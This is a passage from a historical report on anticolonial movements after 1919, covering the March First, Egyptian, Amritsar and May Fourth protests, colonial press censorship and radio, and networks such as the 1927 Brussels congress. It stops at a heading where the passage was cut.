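Some petitioners asked for much less than independence. In June 1919 the man later famous as Ho Chi Minh, who was living in Paris and signed himself Nguyen Ai Quoc, sent the delegations eight demands. They included an amnesty for political prisoners, freedom of the press, equal justice and Vietnamese representatives in the French parliament. His demands resembled other French subjects' calls for equality, and he presented them as a first step while Vietnam waited for self-determination.

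### The March First movement in Korea

Japan had annexed Korea in 1910 and governed it through generals and military police. In January 1919 the former emperor Gojong died, and many Koreans believed the Japanese had poisoned him. On 8 February Korean students in Tokyo issued a declaration of independence. In Seoul, leaders of the Korean religion Cheondogyo prepared another with Protestants and Buddhists. They chose to issue it on 1 March because mourners would fill the city for Gojong's funeral two days later.

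Thirty-three religious leaders signed Korea's declaration of independence. Most of them met in a restaurant on 1 March 1919, read it aloud and waited for the police to arrest them, while students read it to a crowd in a nearby park. Demonstrations spread to almost every part of the country over the next two months as churches, Cheondogyo congregations and schools passed on copies of the text. The Japanese authorities had banned political organisations but left these networks in place.

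Japanese officials counted 553 dead and about 12,500 arrests. The Korean nationalist historian Park Eun-sik, writing in exile the following year, put the dead at about 7,500, the arrests at 47,000 and the protesters at two million. A South Korean database that historians compiled for the movement's centenary gives between 800,000 and about one million protesters, and fewer than 1,000 deaths. In the worst incident, on 15 April, soldiers shut villagers in a church at Jeam-ri, fired on them and set the building on fire, killing more than twenty.

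### The revolution in Egypt

Britain had occupied Egypt since 1882 and declared it a protectorate in 1914 as a wartime measure. Two days after the armistice of November 1918, the politician Saad Zaghlul led a small delegation to the British high commissioner and asked to take Egypt's case to Paris. The British refused. Zaghlul's supporters collected signatures across the country authorising the delegation (*wafd* in Arabic) to speak for Egypt.

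The British arrested Zaghlul on 8 March 1919 and deported him to Malta. Students marched the next day, and strikes and sabotage of railways and telegraph lines followed. On 16 March several hundred women demonstrated in Cairo, which Manela believes was unprecedented on that scale. Christians and Muslims marched behind flags with both a cross and a crescent. British troops killed at least 800 Egyptians by the summer, and some estimates reach 3,000.

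In the Carnegie Council interview, Manela describes how British diplomats in Paris told Wilson's advisers that Egyptians were rioting because they expected American help, and would stop if the United States recognised the protectorate. The diplomats also blamed the unrest on Islamic fanaticism and Bolshevism. Wilson hesitated, then agreed in April. That month a new high commissioner, General Edmund Allenby, released Zaghlul and let him travel to Paris, but the conference would not receive him. The delegation became a political party, the Wafd, and kept pressing Britain. In 1922 Britain declared Egypt independent but kept control of its defence and the Suez Canal.

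### The Rowlatt protests and Amritsar

More than a million Indians had served overseas in the war, and in 1917 the British government had declared that it aimed to develop self-government in India gradually, within the empire. But in March 1919 the government of India passed the Rowlatt Act, which extended wartime powers to hold political suspects without trial. Every Indian member of the legislative council who was not a government official opposed it.

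Gandhi called on Indians to fast and close their shops on 6 April, in his first campaign across all of India. In Amritsar, in the Punjab, officials deported two local leaders on 10 April. Troops fired on the crowd that protested, and rioters killed five Europeans. Three days later Brigadier-General Reginald Dyer led soldiers to a walled public garden, the Jallianwala Bagh, where thousands of people had gathered despite a ban on meetings. Many were villagers visiting for a festival. He ordered his men to fire without warning, and they continued for about ten minutes. The official inquiry counted 379 dead, while the Congress's inquiry estimated about 1,000.

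Dyer told the official inquiry that he had wanted to make an impression throughout the Punjab. Gandhi suspended the campaign on 18 April because of the violence, and his decision and the repression together ended the protests within weeks. But the massacre and the praise Dyer received from many British people convinced Indians who had trusted British justice that they had been wrong. Gandhi still urged cooperation with the government's reforms at the end of 1919 and turned to non-cooperation only in 1920.

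### The May Fourth movement in China

China had joined the Allies in 1917 and sent about 140,000 labourers to work behind the lines in France. Its delegates in Paris wanted back the port of Qingdao and the other rights in Shandong province that Japan had taken from Germany in 1914. Britain and France had secretly promised those rights to Japan. China's government had also accepted Japan's position there in 1918, while borrowing Japanese money. On 30 April 1919 Wilson, Lloyd George and the French prime minister, Georges Clemenceau, gave the rights to Japan.

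On 4 May about 3,000 students marched in Beijing. They burned the house of a minister they held responsible and beat up a diplomat. Police arrested 32 of them, and one student later died of his injuries. After the police jailed about a thousand more students in early June, merchants in Shanghai closed their shops and at least 60,000 workers went on strike. The government dismissed three officials, and on 28 June the Chinese delegates refused to sign the peace treaty. Japan gave up control of the territory in 1922, after further negotiations in Washington.

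### How much did Wilson matter?

The protests in China had the closest link to Paris, since they followed directly from a decision Wilson had helped to make. In Korea and Egypt, leaders timed their demands to the conference and addressed them to it. The link was weaker in India, where politicians had appealed to Wilson but the crowds of April 1919 were protesting against a law made in Delhi.

Matthew Connelly, another reviewer in the roundtable that Maddux and colleagues published, identified a weakness in the design of Manela's study. All four countries had both visible enthusiasm for Wilson and large protests, so comparing them cannot show that the enthusiasm caused the protests. Connelly asked why so many other colonial capitals stayed comparatively quiet, and whether people in North and West Africa had not heard Wilson's message or had some other reason not to act on it. Manela replied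 that he chose the four because their upheavals coincided and because they suited his skills and interests. This is a fair account of how historians pick subjects, but it does not answer Connelly's objection.

The war is the main rival explanation. Westad doubts that Wilson's phrases did as much to discredit Western rule as the sight of Europeans slaughtering one another on the Western Front. He also notes that mass rallies against foreigners had begun in Chinese cities in the 1890s, and that Sarekat Islam in the Dutch East Indies was already strong early in the war. Manela accepts that the war undermined the old order but doubts that it alone can explain the upheavals.

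People outside Europe had also suffered more directly from the war. In Egypt, the British had conscripted peasants as labourers and requisitioned their grain and animals. The political scientist Ellis Goldberg argued in 1992 that peasants who tore up railway lines were trying to stop trains from carrying away their food. In India, prices had risen steeply and influenza had killed at least twelve million people. These grievances help explain why so many people joined protests that lawyers and students had started, but not why the leaders of such different countries all appealed to Woodrow Wilson.

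Those leaders may have used Wilson's language because it was useful. Connelly raises the possibility that Wilson only gave them slogans for programmes they would have pursued anyway. Cemil Aydin provides some evidence for this, though he does not present it that way. The leaders of the defeated Ottoman Empire also appealed to Wilson's principles in their official memorandum to the conference, hoping to save what they could of their empire. David Patterson makes nearly the opposite criticism, that the nationalists idolised Wilson and were unrealistically confident. Manela answers that liberals in Europe and the United States shared their hopes and disappointment.

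The slogan of self-determination could matter even to people who adopted it for tactical reasons. Zaghlul, who had served as a minister under the British occupation, knew what Egyptians wanted without Wilson's help, but the Paris Peace Conference gave him a deadline, an audience and a reason to collect signatures. These helped with what this report calls coordination, even though outside recognition never came.

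Westad disagrees with Manela most seriously about Lenin. He argues that colonial nationalists saw the Bolsheviks as an alternative to Wilson in 1918 and 1919, before the Paris peace conference disappointed them. Manela read newspapers and nationalists' writings and found that the nationalists knew about socialism, but did not widely see the Bolshevik revolution as a model until the Bolsheviks had secured power and Wilson had failed the nationalists. He also notes that communist parties multiplied in the colonies only in the early 1920s. Manela's chronology seems right for most of the leaders in his four countries. But Lenin influenced events earlier, since Wilson would probably not have used the word "self-determination" if the Bolsheviks had not forced it into the debate over the peace.

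In *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), the political theorist Adom Getachew goes further, arguing that Wilson and the South African statesman Jan Smuts took a revolutionary principle from the Bolsheviks and remade it to preserve racial hierarchy in the new League of Nations. On this view, Wilson had never promised the colonies self-determination, so he had no promise to break. Her account explains the outcome in Paris well and is compatible with Manela's, which depends on what people thought Wilson had promised.

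### What the refusal changed

The conference gave the victors charge of the German and Ottoman territories and rejected a Japanese proposal to write racial equality into the League's founding covenant. The proposal won eleven of the seventeen votes on the League commission, but Wilson, who chaired it, ruled that the clause needed unanimous support. Japan had its own reasons for proposing the clause, and was killing Korean protesters that same month.

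Aydin agrees with Manela that anticolonial argument changed after 1919. Before the war, many nationalists had tried to prove that their people were civilised enough to govern themselves. Afterwards they more often claimed self-determination as a right that no people had to earn, though European officials and some nationalists kept using the test of civilisation. Aydin adds that Muslim and Asian writers had accused Europe of betraying its own principles long before Wilson. He also thinks that Turkey's success mattered. Mustafa Kemal's army overturned the peace terms by force and won better ones in 1923, which was far more than anyone had gained by petitioning.

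Rulers also changed their policies. Japan replaced the military police in Korea with civilian police and allowed some Korean newspapers, but it also enlarged the police force. Korean exiles founded a provisional government in Shanghai in April 1919, with Rhee as its president, and it lasted until Japan's defeat in 1945.

Some people whom Wilson had disappointed turned to Lenin. Mao Zedong, then 25, had written to friends about both men, and after the decision on Shandong he wrote about Russia as the example for other countries to follow. In July 1920 Ho Chi Minh read Lenin's theses on the colonies in a French newspaper, and he later recalled weeping with joy. That December he voted with the majority of the French Socialist Party to join the Communist International.

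## How did newspapers and radio spread the idea, and how well did censorship work?

Ho Chi Minh could read Lenin's theses on the colonies in a newspaper because he was living in Paris. In Vietnam, a French decree of 1898 required government permission for any newspaper in Vietnamese, while French citizens there could publish in French fairly freely. Other colonial governments made a similar distinction. They worried more about what printers might sell to the wider population than about what a few educated people read in a European language.

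### How a newspaper could make a nation

According to Benedict Anderson's *Imagined Communities*, Europe's first printers sold mainly to the small, educated minority across the continent who read Latin. After about 150 years they had saturated that market, and they turned to the far larger number of people who knew only their everyday language. Printers couldn't make much money from a single local dialect, so they combined related dialects into a smaller number of standard written languages. People who might have struggled to understand one another in conversation could now read the same text. Anderson calls this commercial publishing in everyday languages print capitalism.

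Readers gradually became aware that they shared a written language with hundreds of thousands of other people, and only with them. The daily newspaper strengthened this awareness. Each issue was out of date by the next morning, so its buyers all read it at nearly the same time. A man reading alone could be confident that thousands of strangers were doing the same, and he saw identical copies with his neighbours and at the barber's. Anderson calls this a "mass ceremony". A front page also puts together events with little in common except their date, and readers learn to treat them as the news of one society. Anderson thinks this is how people come to feel that they belong with strangers they will never meet.

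Anderson's colonial example is a story that the Indonesian journalist Mas Marco Kartodikromo published in instalments in 1924. A young man in the Javanese city of Semarang reads in a newspaper that a destitute vagrant has died by the roadside, and he grows angry at the social system that made people so poor. Marco calls him "our young man" without explaining who "we" are. Anderson concludes that readers of Indonesian already saw themselves as a group, and that Dutch censors did not belong to it even if they could read every word. The Dutch later interned Marco in a camp in New Guinea, where he died in 1932.

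A pronoun in one story is weak evidence of what thousands of readers felt. Anderson's theory also fits some colonies badly. José Rizal wrote *Noli Me Tangere* (1887), the most famous novel of Filipino nationalism, in Spanish, which most Filipinos could not read. Anderson himself notes that in many former colonies, especially in Africa, only a tiny part of the population uses the national language in speech or writing.

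If a shared written language can create a community, a government can try to prevent that by controlling how languages are written. Anderson gives two examples from outside the colonial empires. The Thai government discouraged foreign missionaries from devising scripts for hill peoples' languages and publishing in them, but cared little which languages the hill peoples spoke. Speakers of different Turkic languages could once read one another's writing in Arabic script, until Turkey imposed the Roman alphabet on its citizens and the Soviet Union imposed first the Roman and then the Cyrillic alphabet on its Turkic peoples.

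### Reading aloud

The Indian census of 1901 found that only about one person in twenty could read and write. Newspapers reached many more people because readers shared them, as enslaved people on Dominica had done a century earlier. A schoolteacher, shopkeeper or student would read a paper aloud to a group of villagers, and some villages ran a small library around a single subscription. Bal Gangadhar Tilak's Marathi weekly *Kesari* (The Lion) sold about 20,000 copies by 1908, but no one knows how many people heard it read aloud.

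Reading aloud both extends and changes Anderson's theory, in which each person reads the newspaper silently and has to imagine the other readers. People who listened together could see who nodded, ask questions and argue about what to do. They learned more about their neighbours this way than about distant strangers, and they needed to know what their neighbours thought before they could organise a boycott or a strike. An official could confiscate a newspaper much more easily than he could find out what a dozen people had said about it.

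### Press laws in British India

British officials had disagreed about the Indian press since the days of the East India Company. Thomas Munro, the governor of Madras in the 1820s, saw an "incompatibility" between a free press and "the domination of strangers". The Company deported or ruined several British editors who criticised it. B. M. Sankhdher describes the harshest case. Lieutenant-Colonel William Robinson wrote a short letter about army promotions to the *Calcutta Journal* in May 1822. The government ordered him to leave India within 24 hours despite his poor health, and he died on the way to England. The government lifted most press controls in 1835 and briefly restored licensing during the revolt of 1857.

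In March 1878 Lord Lytton's government passed the Vernacular Press Act in a single sitting, towards the end of a famine that had killed millions. Magistrates could now make the printer of any Indian-language newspaper sign a bond not to stir up disaffection, and could also demand a cash deposit. A printer who broke the bond could lose the deposit and eventually his press, with no appeal to a court. English-language newspapers were exempt.

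Within a week of the act, the *Amrita Bazar Patrika*, a Calcutta weekly published in Bengali and English, switched entirely to English. Its owners escaped the act but lost readers who knew only Bengali, which was roughly what Lytton wanted. However, lawyers and teachers in Bombay and Madras who didn't know Bengali could now read the whole paper. Another Bengali weekly, *Som Prakash*, closed for about a year after officials demanded a bond. Surendranath Banerjea's Indian Association held a large protest meeting in Calcutta, and Lytton's successor repealed the act within four years of its passage.

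Prosecutors could still use the sedition clause of the penal code, which since 1870 had made it a crime to excite disaffection towards the government. In June 1897 Tilak's newspaper *Kesari* defended Shivaji, a seventeenth-century king of western India, for killing an enemy general when the two met. A week later two brothers shot the British official who ran the hated plague measures in Poona. The prosecution did not show that Tilak had any part in the attack. The judge told the jury that disaffection simply meant the absence of affection. The six European jurors outvoted the three Indians to convict Tilak, who spent about a year in prison.

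His second conviction was more serious. In April 1908 a bomb meant for a magistrate killed two British women in Bihar, and *Kesari* argued that government repression had produced the bombers. Tilak spoke to the jury in his own defence for more than 20 hours, and newspapers all over India reported the trial. The jury split along racial lines again, and he spent six years in prison in Burma. Bombay's mill workers, most of whom probably could not read his paper, struck for six days, one for each year of the sentence. Soldiers shot and killed more than a dozen people.

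The government had made Tilak the best-known politician in India, but it had removed him from politics for six years. His colleagues kept publishing *Kesari* in more careful language. When Tilak came home in 1914, he professed loyalty to the Crown, and two years later he campaigned for home rule within the empire. He had learned what he could safely print, though his private opinions may not have changed.

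India's Press Act of 1910 let officials punish publishers without first winning a trial. Anyone opening a new press normally had to deposit between 500 and 2,000 rupees, and provincial governments could keep the money if they disliked what the press printed. The act covered hints, allusions and metaphors. Publishers could appeal to a high court, but in 1913 the chief justice in Calcutta complained that an ingenious official could stretch the wording to cover almost anything. The government repealed the act in 1922 and brought back similar powers in 1931, during Gandhi's campaign of civil disobedience.

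### What officials read and what they banned

From 1868 officials also compiled a printed catalogue of the books that publishers in British India registered. An article in *The New York Review of Books* puts the total at about 200,000 titles by 1905, far more than France published during the whole Enlightenment. The volumes for Bengal alone filled at least 7,500 pages. Clerks and librarians completed sixteen columns for each book, and some of them wrote short reviews. Harinath De, who became imperial librarian in Calcutta, had mastered sixteen languages, according to *Censorship, state and formation of literature*. He and his colleagues readily called erotic passages "filthy", even in stories about Hindu gods, but they often praised a book's style or scholarship.

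For decades officials made little use of this knowledge against authors. After 1905, when the government divided Bengal into two provinces and Bengalis responded with boycotts and, in a few cases, bombs, police and prosecutors began searching poems, plays and songs for sedition. The American historian Robert Darnton, in *Books in the British Raj* (2001), sees a contradiction in what he calls liberal imperialism, because the British believed in a free press and fair trials but could not allow Indians to use either to challenge British rule. Lawyers therefore argued at length about whether a goddess in a Bengali song stood for India and her demons for the British. Prospect's review of Darnton's *Censors at Work* criticizes his method for leaving it vague what counts as censorship. The criticism is partly fair, since punishing an author after publication is different from checking every page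 in advance, though authors in Bengal had to be careful in either case.

Barrier's *Banned* (1974) lists about 1,200 titles, not counting newspapers, that the British banned between 1907 and independence in 1947. Barrier worked from surviving copies, so the true number may be higher. The listed bans average about 30 a year, while the earlier catalogue had grown by more than 5,000 titles a year. The periods differ, and some of the banned works came from abroad, but the government clearly banned only a very small share of what Indians could read. It targeted works that openly attacked British rule and left alone the histories, religious revivals and vernacular literature from which Partha Chatterjee thinks Indian nationalism grew.

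Some authors welcomed a ban. On the evening of 6 April 1919, during the protests against the Rowlatt Act, Gandhi and his colleagues sold copies of *Hind Swaraj* in the streets of Bombay to break the law. By Gandhi's account, buyers paid far more than the cover price and knew they might go to prison. The government replied that the ban covered only the original edition and that selling a reprint was no offence, which, Gandhi recalled, disappointed people.

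### Presses beyond the border

In 1535 the French king François I banned the printing of all books in his kingdom on pain of hanging. Anderson points out that the ban could not work because Protestant cities and states lay along France's eastern border. Printers in Geneva alone produced 527 editions between 1550 and 1564. The British rulers of India had the same problem on a larger scale, since Indian migrants could print wherever another government let them.

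*Ghadar* (Revolt), the best-known of these foreign papers, began in San Francisco on 1 November 1913. It was the weekly of an association formed that year by Punjabi labourers on the American west coast, many of them former soldiers. The scholar Har Dayal edited it, and it appeared first in Urdu and soon in Punjabi. The masthead described it as an enemy of British rule, and an early issue advertised for brave soldiers, offering death as the pay and liberty as the pension. Migrants received it free in Canada, Hong Kong, Manila, Singapore and East Africa. British officials banned it from India and opened the mail to find it, but copies got through inside private letters and in travellers' luggage.

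When war broke out in August 1914, the Ghadar leaders told readers to go home and start the revolt. Several thousand Punjabis returned over the following months. The police met the ships, interned some passengers and confined others to their villages. Those who remained free hoped that Indian soldiers would mutiny in February 1915, but a police informer gave away the date and the army disarmed the suspected units. Special courts sentenced dozens of men to death.

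British censors failed to keep *Ghadar* from its readers, and it persuaded many of them to risk their lives. The movement failed for other reasons. Its members came from distant places and had little organisation in Punjab, where most people did not join them and prominent Sikhs denounced them. They had also announced their plans in *Ghadar*, which British agents in San Francisco read, and this helped the police prepare.

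### Azikiwe's newspapers in West Africa

Nnamdi Azikiwe, a Nigerian who had studied and taught in the United States, was prosecuted for sedition as editor of the *African Morning Post* in the Gold Coast, now Ghana. In May 1936 the paper had printed an article by the Sierra Leonean trade unionist I. T. A. Wallace-Johnson, who wrote that Europeans in Africa worshipped a god named Deceit. A court sentenced Azikiwe to six months in prison, but he won his appeal because the prosecution had not properly proved that he was the editor on the day the article appeared.

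Azikiwe moved to Lagos and started the *West African Pilot* in November 1937. Earlier Lagos papers were written mainly for a small circle of professional families. He used large headlines, sold the *Pilot* for a penny and printed news from provincial towns, where he soon opened more papers. During a general strike in 1945, the government closed the *Pilot* and a sister paper for about five weeks, which helped make him a hero to the strikers.

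His papers were in English, so they do not fit Anderson's account of everyday languages. But English let clerks in Port Harcourt and Lagos who had different mother tongues read the same reports about Nigeria. Newspapers could also divide those readers. In 1948 the *Pilot*, which many people considered an Igbo paper, and a rival close to Yoruba politicians attacked each other so fiercely that people in Lagos bought up machetes.

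Protestant missionaries had made a press like Azikiwe's possible. They wanted every convert to read the Bible, so they wrote down African languages, shipped presses from Europe and trained African printers. *The Long-Term Effects of the Printing Press in sub-Saharan Africa* (Cagé and Rueda, 2016) estimates that a press cost about 25 years of an average worker's wages. Catholic missions did not help bring presses to the region, and colonial governments kept theirs for official business. A paper for black readers appeared in South Africa in 1837 and a mission newspaper in Nigeria in 1859. Abidjan, in the French colony of Ivory Coast, had no newspaper owned and edited by an African until 1935.

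To test whether these early presses still affect people's habits, Cagé and Rueda mapped 723 Protestant missions that existed in 1903, 27 of which had a press, and matched them with surveys from 2005 and 2008 in 19 African countries. They looked only at people living within 100 kilometres of a mission, to avoid comparing favoured areas with remote ones. People who lived nearer to a former mission press read newspapers more, trusted others more and had more schooling. In democracies, they were also more likely to say they had joined a march or other collective action, though no more likely to vote. Living near a mission without a press made no difference to newspaper reading.

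The effects are small. Being one standard deviation closer to a press is associated with a rise in newspaper reading of 5.3 per cent of a standard deviation, and a rise in trust of 8.1 per cent. Missions with presses had also arrived earlier and run more schools. Cagé and Rueda adjusted for these differences and found that mission size alone had no similar effect, but they accept that they cannot fully separate printing from everything else these missions did.

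The results support the idea that print leaves lasting habits of reading and joining in, but they cannot show that it made anyone oppose colonial rule. Ivory Coast, despite its late start, became independent in August 1960, two months before Nigeria. Comparing two colonies provides very little evidence, and researchers have compared literacy and independence across many more.

### What radio changed

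Radio listeners did not need to be literate, and a whole café or courtyard could listen to one set. Stations could broadcast from countries where the colonial police had no authority. Colonial governments could jam the signal, punish listeners or restrict the sale of sets, but they could not stop a broadcast at the border as they could a parcel of newspapers. But before cheap transistor sets spread in the late 1950s, most radios were expensive and needed mains electricity or heavy batteries.

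A transmitter inside the colony was vulnerable to the police, as the short life of Congress Radio shows. In August 1942 the British arrested Gandhi and almost every other leader of the Indian National Congress within hours of the party's call for Britain to quit India. Newspapers could print little about the protests that followed. Usha Mehta, a 22-year-old student in Bombay, and a few friends set up the secret station, telling listeners only that it was "somewhere in India". They reported strikes and police violence that the newspapers left out, and moved the transmitter from flat to flat. The police caught them in November, after less than three months, and Mehta went to prison for four years. India then had fewer than 200,000 licensed radios for nearly 400 million people, so the direct audience must have been small. In the same months, the exiled nationalist Subhas Chandra Bose was broadcasting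 to India from Berlin, where the police could not raid him.

Gamal Abdel Nasser's Egypt became a permanent base for anticolonial broadcasting. The Voice of the Arabs began in Cairo in July 1953 as a half-hour programme and grew into a station that broadcast for most of the day across North Africa and the Middle East. Its announcers attacked the French in Morocco and the British in Aden, and on 1 November 1954 they broadcast the proclamation with which the National Liberation Front (FLN) began its war in Algeria. Popular songs kept people listening between speeches. Britain took over an Arabic station in Cyprus to compete with Cairo, but most of the station's Arab staff walked out. During the Suez crisis of November 1956, British aircraft bombed Cairo's transmitters, but this interrupted broadcasts only briefly.

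The station lost much of its influence in June 1967, when its announcers reported great victories while Israel was destroying the Egyptian air force. Many listeners never trusted it again.

### Fanon on jamming in Algeria

Frantz Fanon, a psychiatrist from Martinique who worked in an Algerian hospital and then joined the FLN, wrote the most influential account of radio in an anticolonial war. In a 1959 essay, he argued that Algerians had mostly refused to own radios before the war because Radio Alger was run by and for the settlers. This changed at the end of 1956, when leaflets announced the frequencies of a new FLN station, the Voice of Fighting Algeria. According to Fanon, Algerians bought every radio in the shops in less than twenty days.

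The French authorities required people to get a police or army permit to buy a radio, removed batteries from sale and jammed the station. Fanon describes groups of Algerians sitting around a set for an hour while one man held his ear to it, searched for the signal and passed on the few words he caught. Others asked about a particular battle, and he was ashamed to admit he had heard nothing of it. By the end of the evening, the group had pieced together its own version of the news. Fanon thought this drew people into the revolution more deeply than a clear broadcast would have, because they had helped to make the message.

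Fanon was a partisan who was working for the FLN's newspaper in Tunis when he wrote the essay, and he gives almost no evidence beyond what he saw or heard from others. His side had an interest in presenting successful jamming as a French failure. Still, the scene he describes is plausible, and it suggests that jammers could deprive people of accurate news without stopping them from meeting to discuss it. The permits and the shortage of batteries may have hindered the FLN more than the jamming did.

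### A measurement from occupied Italy

Economists have studied the effect of a foreign radio station in German-occupied Italy more carefully than anyone has studied the effect of anticolonial radio. In *War of the Waves*, Gagliarducci, Onorato and colleagues (2020) relied on differences in BBC reception caused by sunspots. The BBC's medium-wave signal reached Italy at night by bouncing off the upper atmosphere. Sunspots disturb that layer, so reception varied from month to month and from town to town for reasons unrelated to the war.

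They calculated the signal's strength in 5,873 municipalities between October 1943 and May 1945. No records show how active the resistance was in each place each month, so they counted episodes in which German or fascist forces killed people in response to it. A one-standard-deviation improvement in the signal raised the number of episodes by about three times the monthly average. That average was one episode for every twenty municipalities, and nearly two-thirds of the municipalities never had one. Reprisals are an indirect measure of resistance, but it is hard to see why they would follow sunspots unless the broadcasts had changed what partisans did.

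The BBC affected resistance mainly by helping people coordinate. After its news bulletins, it broadcast coded messages, such as "The hen laid an egg", to tell partisans about weapons drops and coming attacks. Gagliarducci and colleagues found that good reception in earlier months made no difference, which suggests that the broadcasts didn't work by gradually changing people's minds. Allied stations in southern Italy, which mostly broadcast propaganda, had no visible effect, and neither did the fascist state radio. Towns with better BBC reception during the war did not vote differently in 1946.

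The fascist government had tried to stop people from listening. From 1941 it punished listeners with two months in prison, a fine and the loss of their radio, and it spent heavily on jamming. In one report, the police asked for sets that could receive only one Italian station. Even so, in an Allied survey in newly liberated Sicily, 61 per cent of respondents said they had listened to the BBC, on average 18 times a month.

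These results do not carry over easily to the colonies. Partisans were already fighting, and the BBC was relaying orders from a powerful approaching army. Fanon's listeners had no such army to wait for. Outside broadcasts can also have different effects. Gagliarducci and colleagues cite one study in which Serbian radio increased nationalism among Croats who could receive it, and another in which West German television, watched largely for entertainment, made East Germans more content with their government.

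### What censors gained

Censorship made opposition more expensive. The Press Association of India, which campaigned against the 1910 act, calculated that the government had penalised about 350 presses and 300 newspapers under it, and that the required deposits had prevented another 130 newspapers from starting. The association had a reason to choose high figures, but the last one reflects an effect of censorship that historians usually miss, because they can read what officials banned, often in copies the officials kept, but not what people were afraid to publish.

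Japan's censors in Korea had fewer restraints than British censors in India, who also had to work with courts, a legal Indian press and critics in Parliament. The Japanese censors cut articles from the Korean newspapers that Japan had allowed after the protests of 1919, and seized whole issues. In August 1936 Sohn Kee-chung, a Korean, won the Olympic marathon for Japan, and the *Dong-A Ilbo* printed a photograph of him with the Japanese flag on his shirt painted out. The police arrested several journalists, and the government suspended the paper for nine months. In August 1940 the government closed both of the leading Korean-language dailies.

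By then no one in Korea could publicly call for independence, and censorship and police had prevented another mass movement for twenty years. But Koreans still wanted their own state. Japan announced its surrender on 15 August 1945, and by the end of the month Koreans had set up about 145 local branches of a committee to prepare for independence.

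## How did anticolonial movements learn from one another?

People could learn what others were demanding from newspapers and radio, but movements also needed money, travel papers, practical advice and introductions, which usually came through personal contact. Many of these contacts began in imperial capitals, where colonial subjects could often meet and publish more freely than at home. Thomas and Thompson note that movements copied one another's methods of mobilising people and evading the police, and that a success in one country encouraged people elsewhere.

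### Paris and London between the wars

Goebel finds in *Anti-Imperial Metropolis* that many later anticolonial leaders first became political while living in an imperial capital. By 1930 some 100,000 non-Europeans lived in Paris, which he believes was more than in any other Western city except perhaps New York. Ho Chi Minh lived near the Place d'Italie from 1919 to 1921, and the future Chinese premier Zhou Enlai later took a room about 300 metres away.

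Goebel traces this to the ordinary problems of migrants. *City of Light, City of Revolution* (2015), the Toynbee Prize Foundation's interview with him, describes clubs that found people jobs, gave legal advice, claimed pensions for war veterans and arranged burial plots. The clubs' spokesmen had to deal with French officials, learned how the law treated their members, and could compare experiences with people from other colonies. An Algerian or Vietnamese worker was a French subject, while a Martinican beside him was a citizen, and the difference was hard to justify once they had met. Goebel argues that abuses that had looked local at home began to look like parts of one system.

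Goebel adds that people who had known forced labour in West Africa or a prison in Indochina needed no such lesson. Latin Americans in Paris, who were mostly richer and worried about the United States, had little to do with colonial subjects. The evidence also has a selection problem, because we know most about the migrants who became famous. Goebel shows where these men learned politics, but they might have learned it at home if they had stayed there, as Sukarno did.

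London's anticolonial circles were smaller. The West African Students' Union, founded in 1925, later ran a hostel where students could live and debate. Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935 brought Africans and West Indians in the city together to defend one of Africa's few independent states. In 1937 several of them founded the International African Service Bureau. Its founders included the Trinidadian writers C. L. R. James and George Padmore, and Jomo Kenyatta, later Kenya's first president. The bureau published pamphlets and gave sympathetic members of Parliament questions to ask about the colonies.

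### Asking for reform

Black activists had been holding international meetings since July 1900, when Henry Sylvester Williams, a lawyer from Trinidad, called a Pan-African Conference in London. Only about thirty delegates came, mostly from the Caribbean, the United States and Britain. The American scholar W. E. B. Du Bois helped write their closing address, which asked Britain to grant its black colonies responsible government as soon as practicable. The delegates also petitioned Queen Victoria about forced labour and pass laws in southern Africa, and received a polite reply.

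Du Bois organised the first Pan-African Congress in Paris in February 1919, during the peace conference. Blaise Diagne, who represented Senegal in the French parliament, persuaded Georges Clemenceau to allow it, but the American government refused passports to many people who wanted to attend. The 57 delegates asked for international protection of Africans' land and labour. They wanted Africans to take part in government as fast as their development permitted, which left the colonial powers free to decide that Africans weren't ready.

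The next congress, in 1921, met in London, Brussels and Paris. Delegates in London demanded local self-government and criticised Belgian rule in the Congo. Diagne chaired the Brussels session and pushed through a milder text. He sat in the French parliament and believed in equality within the empire, so he had good reason to oppose Du Bois. A small congress followed in London and Lisbon in 1923. The 1927 congress in New York drew 208 delegates, but most were American and very few came from Africa.

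### Brussels, 1927

In February 1927 a congress in Brussels made a much stronger demand, for national independence. Its manifesto was titled *Against Imperialism and for National Independence! Oppressed Peoples and Oppressed Nations, Unite!* (reprinted in International Press Correspondence, 1927). The delegates founded the League against Imperialism to continue their work.

The Communist International paid for most of the congress, and Petersson's *We Are Neither Visionaries Nor Utopian Dreamers* reconstructs the event from the organisation's archives in Moscow. Willi Münzenberg, a German communist skilled at publicity, organised it. The official record lists 174 delegates from 134 organisations, including 25 from China, seven from India and ten from Africa. Münzenberg said that 104 of the delegates represented colonial countries, but most of those 104 already lived in Europe.

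Moscow budgeted 13,625 dollars to bring anticolonial activists together at a congress against imperialism in Brussels. This included 1,500 dollars for the South African delegation and 500 for Mohammad Hatta's Indonesian students in the Netherlands. The hall, a palace in the middle of the city, cost only 150 dollars to rent. In return for meeting there, the organisers kept Belgian colonialism off the agenda to satisfy the Belgian foreign minister, so the congress did not discuss the Congo.

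A secret committee of communists decided most questions before the delegates debated them. The Japanese communist Sen Katayama reported to Moscow that no outsider had known it existed. But Münzenberg wrote that Jawaharlal Nehru, the delegate of the Indian National Congress, had noticed communists working behind the scenes and had not complained. Nehru spent the congress meeting people from Java, Indochina, Egypt and elsewhere. Soon after returning to India that December, he persuaded his party's annual meeting to pass a resolution for complete independence, although the party did not formally adopt the goal until two years later.

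Messali Hadj, an Algerian who had served in the French army and then moved to Paris to find work, helped found the Étoile Nord-Africaine (North African Star) in 1926. The group at first asked for legal equality. Speaking for it in Brussels, in *Statement of the Delegation of the "Etoile Nord Africaine" ("North African Star")* (Messali, 1927), he said that Algerians had given up hope of France improving their lot, and asked for independence. As proof that North Africans could run their own affairs, he pointed to the people of the Rif in northern Morocco, who had organised themselves and fought European armies for years. But a party he founded in 1937 asked for autonomy within the French Republic instead of independence.

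Arguments also spread between movements that disliked each other. The congress's resolution on black people's rights copied one that followers of the Jamaican activist Marcus Garvey had passed in New York the year before, although Garvey was hostile to communism.

The alliance began to fall apart within months. In April 1927 the Kuomintang, the Chinese nationalist party that had sent delegates to Brussels, turned on its communist partners and killed thousands. Communist International's *The Last Session of the League Against Imperialism* (1929) says that sympathy for the League among nationalists and left-wing socialists "swiftly died away" after the break. Moscow then ordered communists to attack moderate nationalists, and the Étoile cut its ties with the French party in 1928. The African National Congress voted out its president, Josiah Gumede, in 1930, largely because he had returned from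 Brussels and the Soviet Union admiring communism. In 1931 the League expelled Nehru for supporting a truce between Gandhi and the British.

### What Nkrumah's contacts changed

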